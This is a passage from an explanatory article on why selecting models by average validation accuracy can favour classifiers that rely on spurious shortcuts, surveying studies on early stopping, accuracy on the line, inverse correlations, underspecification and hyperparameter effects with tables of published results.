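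| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

On every dataset, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy of the five methods and the lowest worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, its network misclassified more than a quarter of the conflicting pictures, but these errors lowered its average accuracy by only 1.3 points.

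### A validation set with the same bias

In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing models by average accuracy goes wrong because the validation data usually contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, and because average accuracy can dip while a network is unlearning a shortcut, which can end training too soon.

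Validation sets are usually biased like the one in the worked example, because most projects split off their validation data at random. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) reproduces this situation with breast MRI scans, selected so that a feature such as the patient's ethnicity correlates with the presence of a tumour in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. A model that uses the feature can then do well until the final test.

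Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how the selection criterion affects worst-group accuracy on the same four datasets that Liu and colleagues used. For each of seven training methods, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. When they chose the settings and the checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy, ordinary training reached a worst-group test accuracy of 73.5%, averaged over the datasets. When they chose by average validation accuracy, its worst-group test accuracy was 15.6 points lower. For the other six methods, the drop was between 10.4 and 24.4 points.

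Group DRO, which also uses group labels during training, reached 80.5% with the model chosen by worst-group accuracy. Group labels in the validation set therefore improved ordinary training by 15.6 points, and using them in training as well added another 7. The result is striking because most research on shortcuts has focused on the training method.

### How early stopping goes wrong

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds for 50 passes over the data. For part of that time, its accuracy kept rising on conflicting validation pictures but fell on aligned ones. Average accuracy also fell, then later recovered. They interpret this as the network unlearning the shortcut.

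A small fall on aligned examples is enough to hide a large improvement. If aligned accuracy drops from 99% to 98% while conflicting accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, the average changes by

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 15 = −0.2 points

Early stopping then keeps the earlier, worse checkpoint unless average accuracy later recovers. Many implementations leave little time for that. In their main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ended training when validation accuracy had not improved by more than 0.1 points in five passes.

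Early stopping can favour a shortcut even when average accuracy never falls. In the two-weight model described earlier, average accuracy stayed at 95% from step 1 to step 22 and then rose to 100%. A rule that stops training after five steps without improvement would stop at step 6, when the model still gets every conflicting example wrong.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found a similar plateau in text. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, where the word-overlap rule usually works. Average validation accuracy stopped rising after about five passes through the training data, but accuracy on the rare pairs that break this rule kept rising until about the tenth.

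They trained for 20 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best ordinary validation accuracy. The resulting model scored 62.5% on HANS, the test set built to defeat that rule, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that trained for fewer passes. Their accuracies on MultiNLI were almost the same, at 84.5% for the new model and 84.0% for the earlier one. Validation accuracy failed to distinguish the better model from the worse one here, rather than favouring the worse one, so the outcome depended on how long the researchers trained.

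Longer training does not always help, however. Liu and colleagues found that, for methods that emphasise difficult examples, tuning for average accuracy typically led to more training and a weaker penalty on large weights, with much lower worst-group accuracy. Depending on the method, tuning for average accuracy can stop training too early or too late.

*Change is Hard* (2023) isolates the choice of stopping point. For many training methods, it compares the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy to the one with the best worst-group accuracy. The loss in worst-group test accuracy averaged 15.0 points over six datasets:

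| Dataset | Task | Loss in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Disease in chest X-rays | 30.9 points |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | 19.9 points |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 18.6 points |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 13.7 points |
| MIMIC-CXR | Disease in chest X-rays | 5.1 points |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 1.9 points |

Shortcuts don't explain all of this. The benchmark classifies only CelebA and MetaShift as having a spurious correlation, while the main problem in the other datasets is that some classes or kinds of patient are rare. On CheXpert, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, cut the loss to 0.4 points. The difference between CelebA and MetaShift fits the weighted-average formula. The smallest group makes up 0.9% of the training data in CelebA and 8.6% in MetaShift, so conflicting examples have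 more influence on the average in MetaShift.

### The Price of Unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted to know how much a training method loses when nobody has group labels for choosing its settings. Their measure, the *Price of Unawareness*, is

price = (best worst-group accuracy of any candidate) / (worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the highest validation accuracy)

The ratio is the best candidate's worst-group accuracy divided by that of the candidate chosen by accuracy, both measured on the test set. A ratio of 1 means that choosing by accuracy found the best candidate, and a ratio of 1.5 means that the best candidate's worst-group accuracy was 50% higher than the chosen one's.

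The original Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which would have made this test too easy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept its pictures but weighted them so that each group had the same share as in the training data. One picture of a landbird on land then counted as much as nearly 18 pictures of waterbirds on land. This imitates a random split of the training data but has more pictures from the rare groups.

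They compared ordinary training with three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts without group labels:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first one's mistakes appear more often.
- Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks together. The loss for one encourages it to concentrate on easy examples, and the other gives more weight to the examples that the first finds hard.
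- MaskTune trains a network, covers the parts of each picture that an attribution map marks as important, and trains for one more pass on the covered pictures.

For each method, they tried several settings and stopped every run early based on validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the settings with the highest validation accuracy and the average over all settings, which is what picking at random would give:

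| Dataset | Method | Chosen by accuracy | Average over settings | Price of Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 |
| Waterbirds | MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 |
| Waterbirds | LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| CelebA | MaskTune | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |
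| CelebA | LfF | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| CelebA | JTT | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |

On Waterbirds, the best settings would give an accuracy of roughly 68% for LfF, 60% for JTT and 54% for MaskTune, compared with 46% for ordinary training. These estimates come from multiplying the chosen model's accuracy by the ratio of best to chosen accuracy. All three methods could have beaten ordinary training, but only LfF did when settings were selected by accuracy.

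For JTT on both datasets and for MaskTune on Waterbirds, choosing settings by validation accuracy was worse than choosing them at random. For ordinary training, it was much better than random choice, probably because it eliminated settings that trained poorly in general. Validation accuracy can therefore help reject bad networks but still mislead when the remaining candidates differ in how much they use a shortcut.

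Selecting for validation accuracy does more harm to methods designed to reduce shortcuts, because some of their settings make them behave like ordinary training. Those settings tend to have the highest validation accuracy, so selection tends to choose them and remove the method's benefit. In LfF, for example, the main setting, q, controls how strongly the first network concentrates on easy examples. As q approaches zero, that network's loss becomes the ordinary one. If the two networks then make the same predictions, every example gets the same weight, and the second network is trained in the ordinary way too. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried seven values of q from 0.05 to 0.95. When they selected by validation accuracy, they got 0.05 on both Waterbirds and CelebA, while the best values were 0.75 and 0.5 respectively.

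The loss of about 1 point for ordinary training seems to contradict the 15.6-point loss that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the two studies compared different candidates. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried only eight combinations of learning rate and penalty on large weights, and early stopping had already picked each run's checkpoint by accuracy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely and also chose among checkpoints. A small loss shows only that no candidate was much better than the chosen one, which could still be poor.

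The ratio has other limitations. Its numerator is the best result on the test set, which is partly luck and so inflates the ratio. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also excluded settings with a worst-group accuracy of zero, to avoid dividing by zero, and this can hide the most harmful choices. A method with nothing to tune, such as their TAB, has a ratio of 1 by definition. The ratio can also be large when both accuracies are low. In a task with coloured digits, LfF had a ratio of 5.26, but even its best settings reached a worst-group accuracy of only about 16%.

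### Debiasing methods that fall below ordinary training

Liu and colleagues had already shown how much these methods depend on group labels. They tuned three of them twice, once for worst-group validation accuracy and once for average validation accuracy. One was CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction of examples with the highest losses. The worst-group test accuracies on CelebA were:

| Method | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
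|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Ordinary training reached 47.2%, so all three methods fell from well above it to below it. The same happened on Waterbirds, where they dropped to between 44.1% and 62.5%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had tuned ordinary training for the worst group, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair and may explain some of the gap.

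Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, extend the CelebA comparison with results from other papers. They list ordinary training without group labels at 47.7%, still above CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT, but three other methods do better without those labels. DivDis reaches 55.0%, MaskTune 78.0%, and their own method, CoBalT, 81.1% when they use average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training it.

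The figure for MaskTune is hard to reconcile with the 37.0% that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured on CelebA. They used a smaller network and only 15% of the training pictures, and tried several thresholds for deciding which parts of a picture to cover. Their study doesn't establish which of these differences matters, so MaskTune's performance without group labels remains uncertain.

Many published comparisons use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses the checkpoint for every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but the results show what they can achieve with good selection rather than what someone without group labels should expect.

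### Why more validation data does not help

A better-known problem with choosing the highest of many validation scores is that the winning score is partly luck, because each score contains some random error from the finite validation set. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied when this leads a search to settings with a better validation score but a worse test error than settings it had preferred earlier. They reanalysed published tuning runs in which the search had measurably improved on its first settings. About 60% of these runs did not have this problem, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first settings.

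Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested an extreme version by choosing hyperparameters directly on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight network designs on each of five image and text benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the test accuracy of the one that did best on the validation set with that of the one that did best on the test set.

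Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy by between 0.08 and 2.81 points on average, depending on the design and benchmark. In 35 of the 40 cases, this was less than the ordinary variation between runs. The rankings of the eight designs were identical on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, only one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores changed places. However, when only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook a competitor in 18 of the 40 cases.

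The study used random search with only 30 settings per run, and Fregonara and colleagues note that a search guided by its earlier results could inflate scores more. The study's reassuring result also provides no evidence about shortcuts, because the training, validation and test data all came from the same pool, and a shortcut in that pool would raise accuracy on all three.

The two problems affect different parts of a validation score:

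validation score = accuracy on the source of the data + sampling error

Repeated tuning exploits the sampling error in validation accuracy, which shrinks as the validation set grows. A shortcut improves accuracy on the source of the validation data, so a larger sample from that source does not remove this advantage. Selecting models by their accuracy on rare groups would address the shortcut but increase the sampling error. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that selecting by a score based on very few minority examples can lead to a poor model.

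For models A and B from the worked example, a larger validation set makes the wrong choice more likely. If their errors are independent within the aligned and conflicting examples, A beats B about 70% of the time on 100 randomly drawn validation examples, about 95% of the time on 1,000, and almost every time on 10,000.

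## When higher accuracy carries over to new data and when it does not

Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy does harm when another candidate would do better on data where the shortcut fails. However, large comparisons of image classifiers have often found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to do better out of distribution. If this were always true, choosing by accuracy would be reasonable even when shortcuts are likely. Researchers disagree about how often it is true, partly because they have compared different models on different kinds of new data.

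### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that accuracy carries over comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, both on held-out data from the training source and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell close to a rising straight line on many datasets, a pattern now known as *accuracy on the line*.

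The line is straightest on the *probit scale*, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%:

probit(accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Going from 84.1% to 97.7% is therefore the same size step on the probit scale as going from 50% to 84.1%. The scale is useful because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relation between two raw accuracies usually has to curve as models approach that limit.

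The table shows how well a straight line fits some of the results on this scale. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
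| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, other models | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking changed little. For the satellite images, accuracy on the new data was measured in the region of the world where the model did worst, so in this case models with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy.

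Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not away from it. This matters for model selection because developers usually make these choices by validation accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and the new data come from another hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on the new one. Another was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images, where R² was only 0.44.

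### Why a line appears, and how a shortcut can break it

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. For a linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1,

probit(old accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

In the new data, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. This gives

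probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data would have 81.5% on the new data, and one with 99% would have 94.8%. The last term moves models off the line, but it is usually tiny because Δ is nearly perpendicular to θ when there are many dimensions. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003.

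The argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. A shortcut can violate this because training teaches the classifiers to rely on the same feature that changes in the new data.

To see the effect, suppose that the core feature and the shortcut each have mean y and standard deviation 1, and all other inputs are noise. A classifier puts weight a on the core feature, b on the shortcut and the rest on noise. Its probit accuracy is a + b on the old data. If the shortcut's mean changes to ky, its probit accuracy on the new data is a + kb:

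| Model | a | b | Old data | Shortcut half as strong (k = 0.5) | Shortcut uninformative (k = 0) | Shortcut reversed (k = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 72.6% | 70.9% | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 90.3% | 86.4% | 81.6% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

Model 2 beats model 1 everywhere because it relies less on noise. Model 4 has the highest accuracy on the old data because it makes the best use of both features. It is still nearly the best when the shortcut is half as strong, but it falls to chance when the shortcut reverses. Choosing by accuracy on the old data therefore works well between models 1 and 2, but it works between models 2 and 4 only if the shortcut keeps much of its strength.

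### Inverse relations in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues report the same rise and fall for Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022, revised 2023). They took ten image networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze all the layers except the last, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new random seeds. They recorded the result after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

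They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, adding a penalty that pushes the layers to use different features:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the list of features that the frozen network extracts from a picture, and ∇gᵢ(h) measures how the output of layer i responds to small changes in each feature. The sum runs over all training pictures and all pairs of layers. If two layers respond to the same features in the same way, the product of their gradients is large and the loss rises. Setting λ to 10 produced models with a wide range of accuracies.

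For most of the ten networks, longer ordinary training of the last layer slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. This pattern alone would be easy to overlook because accuracy on the original hospitals varied little. Among the models trained for diversity, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the original hospitals and then fell, although this was clearer for some networks than for others.

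Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with standard training methods and no diversity penalty. They found inverse relations of varying strength in four, so the penalty does not explain the whole result. On Waterbirds and a dataset of research papers from different years, they plotted in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy after every training pass of every run. The checkpoints with the best in-distribution accuracy were generally not those with the best out-of-distribution accuracy, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods.

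These trade-offs apply to a particular set of models and are not a limit on what is possible. On Camelyon17, methods that build in knowledge of the task achieve higher in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy than any model in these experiments.

### A linear model of the trade-off

Teney and colleagues proved that a trade-off can arise even in linear regression. With one feature of each kind, their model is

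y = c + e

s = y + αu

where c is the core feature, s is the shortcut, and e and u are random noise. The label y depends on c in the same way everywhere, but α, the amount of noise in the shortcut, can change between data sources.

Suppose that c, e and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that α is 1 in training. A model that uses only c has an average squared error of 1 on any data. The best model for the training data also uses the shortcut, and predicts ½c + ½s. Its average squared error is

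¼ · (1 + α²)

This is 0.5 in training, half the error of the model that uses only c. If α rises to 3 in the new data, the error becomes 2.5. The two models have equal error when α is √3, or about 1.73, so the shortcut still helps if its noise increases only slightly. A shortcut can do harm without reversing if it becomes much less reliable than it was in training.

### Why earlier comparisons missed the pattern

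The inverse relation disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only some of their models. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar accuracy on the original hospitals but widely varying accuracy on the new one. Differences between the networks' typical accuracy at the new hospital hid the inverse relation within each network. A previous large study had also reported a vertical line.

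Comparing many architectures doesn't necessarily show how in-distribution accuracy relates to accuracy on new data, because different networks often learn similar features. Choosing models by validation accuracy before comparing them makes the problem worse. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark for shortcuts, which tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy and then found no relation between the two accuracies. All its models scored 98% to 99% in distribution, so the comparison left out any that had given up some in-distribution accuracy to do better on new data.

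This criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, who varied the length of training and the hyperparameters and still found lines on several datasets. Their results are good evidence about those datasets, but they do not show that a new dataset will behave the same way.

### Wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the label. They compared clean training labels with labels to which they had added noise with a probability of 0.5:

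| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relation was positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high levels. In both tasks, the shortcut alone did not reverse the relation.

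The likely reason is that the core feature cannot predict a wrong label. A network that fits every label must memorise the wrong ones from other details of the input, which makes it sensitive to changes in those details. Early stopping and stronger penalties on large weights can prevent a perfect fit, and the positive relation remained in networks trained that way.

More data does not solve this problem, because it also contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a linear classifier with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones. With label noise, a larger training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Without label noise, it raised both.

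The satellite experiment used an extreme noise level of 0.5, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is. Label noise is not always necessary, since Teney and colleagues found inverse relations without adding any. In their linear model, a shortcut that becomes less reliable is enough to produce one.

### Underspecification

Sometimes accuracy on the old data is uninformative about how a model will perform on new data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out accuracy. These models may behave differently on new data.

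One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. A rate of 0.3 per day fits both β = 0.8 with D = 2 and β = 0.4 with D = 10. But the share of the population infected at the peak would be about 8% in the first case and 40% in the second. More precise early counts would hardly help to choose between the two.

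D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that predicts eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants usually occur together, so a model can use any one of them in place of the others. They built 1,000 models with different choices of variants. All performed similarly on British people, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

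In a true trade-off, unlike in underspecification, a model can do better on new data only by losing some accuracy on the old data. The surgical ink in the skin-lesion example creates such a conflict. Models trained the same way should show much the same fault under a trade-off, but they can differ widely under underspecification. An underspecified procedure therefore needs another test to choose between equally accurate models, while fixing a trade-off requires accepting a lower validation score.

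Camelyon17 appears to involve both underspecification and a trade-off. Teney and colleagues' networks had similar accuracy at the original hospitals but differed in accuracy at the new one, which is underspecification. In most of these networks, further training of the last layer raised accuracy on one of the two groups of data and lowered it on the other.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

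A test on new data can miss a shortcut that still works there. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the evidence for accuracy on the line. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test robustness to shortcuts but does not change the shortcut in a way that harms models that rely on it.

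An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a suitable test requires the link between the shortcut and the label to reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. Both papers find that benchmarks with such a change do not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. Similarly, in the four-model example, halving the shortcut's strength barely changes the ranking, while reversing it puts the most accurate model last.

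Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to detect the tube. Testing the model on untreated patients would expose this, but testing it on data from a second hospital would not if those patients had also received treatment before their X-rays.

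Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading benchmarks and found that in most of them, models with higher accuracy on the original data still tend to have higher accuracy on new data ("accuracy on the line"). They recommend looking for data in which some outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual correlations.

Their argument limits what we can conclude from accuracy on the line, but the pattern is still real. If a benchmark resembles the conditions in which people will use the model, a strong positive relation is a good reason to choose by accuracy, though it is weak evidence that the chosen model would stay accurate if the shortcut changed.

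### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark can also contain examples on which a shortcut fails, but these failures can be hidden when accuracy is averaged with examples on which the shortcut works. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *OODSelect*, a method for finding such cases. It searches the new data for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

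The search starts from a table of results in which zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise. A variable sⱼ is 1 if example j belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then

Aᵢ(s) = Σⱼ sⱼzᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

For a chosen subset size S, OODSelect looks for the values of s that minimise

corr(in-distribution accuracy, A(s)) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

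The correlation is calculated across models on the probit scale and ranges from 1 for a perfect rising line to −1 for a perfect falling one. The second term keeps the subset close to the desired size. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and optimizes them all by gradient descent.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues applied this to several benchmarks, three of which show how much the results vary:

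- For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth.
- For Terra Incognita, they trained 2,980 models to recognise animals at three camera locations and tested them on 6,122 pictures from a fourth.
- For PACS, they trained 2,804 models to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on 3,929 sketches.

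On the full test sets, the correlations were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.81. The table compares the subsets found by OODSelect with two controls of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the examples that models misclassified most often:

| Test data | Subset size | Share of test data | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
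| Chest X-rays | 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 | 16% | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The line for 70% of the X-rays can fall while the line for all of them rises, because large gains on the other 30% can outweigh small losses on the 70%.

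The correlations measure the direction and consistency of the relation, not the size of the differences in accuracy. Even a correlation of −0.99 could occur when the models differ only slightly in accuracy.

### Are the subsets cherry-picked?

OODSelect searches for negative correlations, so finding some is not surprising in itself. With enough examples to choose from, it could collect the ones that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong.

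Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the models at random. They used 60% to find the subsets, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Lucky guesses by particular models would not recur in models that were not used in the search. For chest X-rays, they also searched with some families of architectures and tested on others, which weakened the relation but did not change their conclusion.

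The random subsets show that a smaller test set does not by itself reverse the relation. Another control, made up of the most-misclassified examples, tests whether OODSelect merely finds difficult or mislabelled pictures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe its correlations as close to zero, but several are clearly negative, including −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the effect in smaller subsets, but it cannot explain the result for 50,000 X-rays, where the control has a correlation of 0.80.

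Wrong labels can produce a falling line without any shortcut. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. With two classes and models that are equally good on correctly and wrongly labelled pictures, the line falls only if more than half of the labels are wrong. For the subset of 50,000, that would mean errors in at least 35% of the whole test set, which is hard to believe. But a much smaller subset could consist largely of labelling errors.

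The evidence is weaker for the other two benchmarks. On Terra Incognita, the 1,000-picture subset has a correlation of −0.77, but its rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme models, is only −0.22. The evidence for a real reversal is stronger with 1,500 pictures, where the rank correlation is −0.54, compared with −0.10 for the most-misclassified control. On PACS, the rank correlation is +0.35, so a few unusual models may account for the negative figure in the table, and there is little evidence of a hidden reversal.

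Even when a reversal is real, identifying a shortcut takes a counterfactual test to find out which feature the models use. Differences in the data can suggest where to look. The selected wildlife pictures include partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the excluded ones look more like the training data. In a subset of the chest X-rays, 68% of patients have certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall.

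### When to expect each pattern

The studies disagree less once their conditions are clear:

| Pattern | Conditions that favour it | Result of choosing by validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The new data resemble the old, or the shortcut keeps most of its strength | A good choice for the new data |
| Similar validation accuracy, varying accuracy on new data | Several rules fit the old data equally well, but only some work on the new data | An arbitrary choice |
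| Accuracy on new data falls as validation accuracy rises | The shortcut improves predictions on the old data but reverses or becomes much noisier, or models memorise many wrong labels | A worse choice for the new data |
| No model does well on new data | Nearly all the useful features change | Little difference |

Teney and colleagues suggest that the less favourable patterns become more likely as the old and new data differ more, though they call this ordering informal. The pattern also depends on what changes. The line stayed almost intact on satellite images from later years, but a small change to a single feature could break it if every model relied on that feature.

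The relation between accuracy on the original data and on new data also depends on how widely the candidate models vary. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relation and Teney and colleagues found a negative one, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two unseen hospitals. Their 944 models covered many architectures and training settings, while Teney and colleagues compared versions of the same network. A wide range of models can produce a strong positive correlation because good models beat poor ones on both the original and the new data. Developers usually choose between candidates that are all fairly good, and among those the relation can be much weaker or even negative.

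## How individual hyperparameters change reliance on shortcuts

The candidates in a search usually differ in a few settings, such as learning rate, batch size and network size. If a setting affects how much a network relies on a shortcut, searching over that setting produces candidates that differ in shortcut reliance, whether or not anyone intends it. For some settings, researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect.

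### Learning rate

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts. Most of their datasets pair a difficult image with an easy cue. In Colored MNIST the cue is the colour of a handwritten digit, in Double MNIST it is a second, brighter digit, and in MNIST-CIFAR it is a digit next to a small photograph. They trained most networks until they classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data in which the cue no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on these data generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the rates they tried, with worst-group accuracy for CelebA:

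| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
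| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001–0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They added a white 4×4-pixel patch to the images in four standard datasets of digits, clothes and objects, and the patch's position always indicated the class. The difference in accuracy between test images with and without the patch was larger after training with a high learning rate, for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. However, they don't report the learning rates or the size of the effect, so this is much weaker evidence than the measurements of Barsbey and colleagues.

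The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that they differ in how many training examples conflict with the shortcut. Between 2.5% and 10% of the examples did in most of Barsbey and colleagues' runs, while Suhail and Sethi's data had no such examples.

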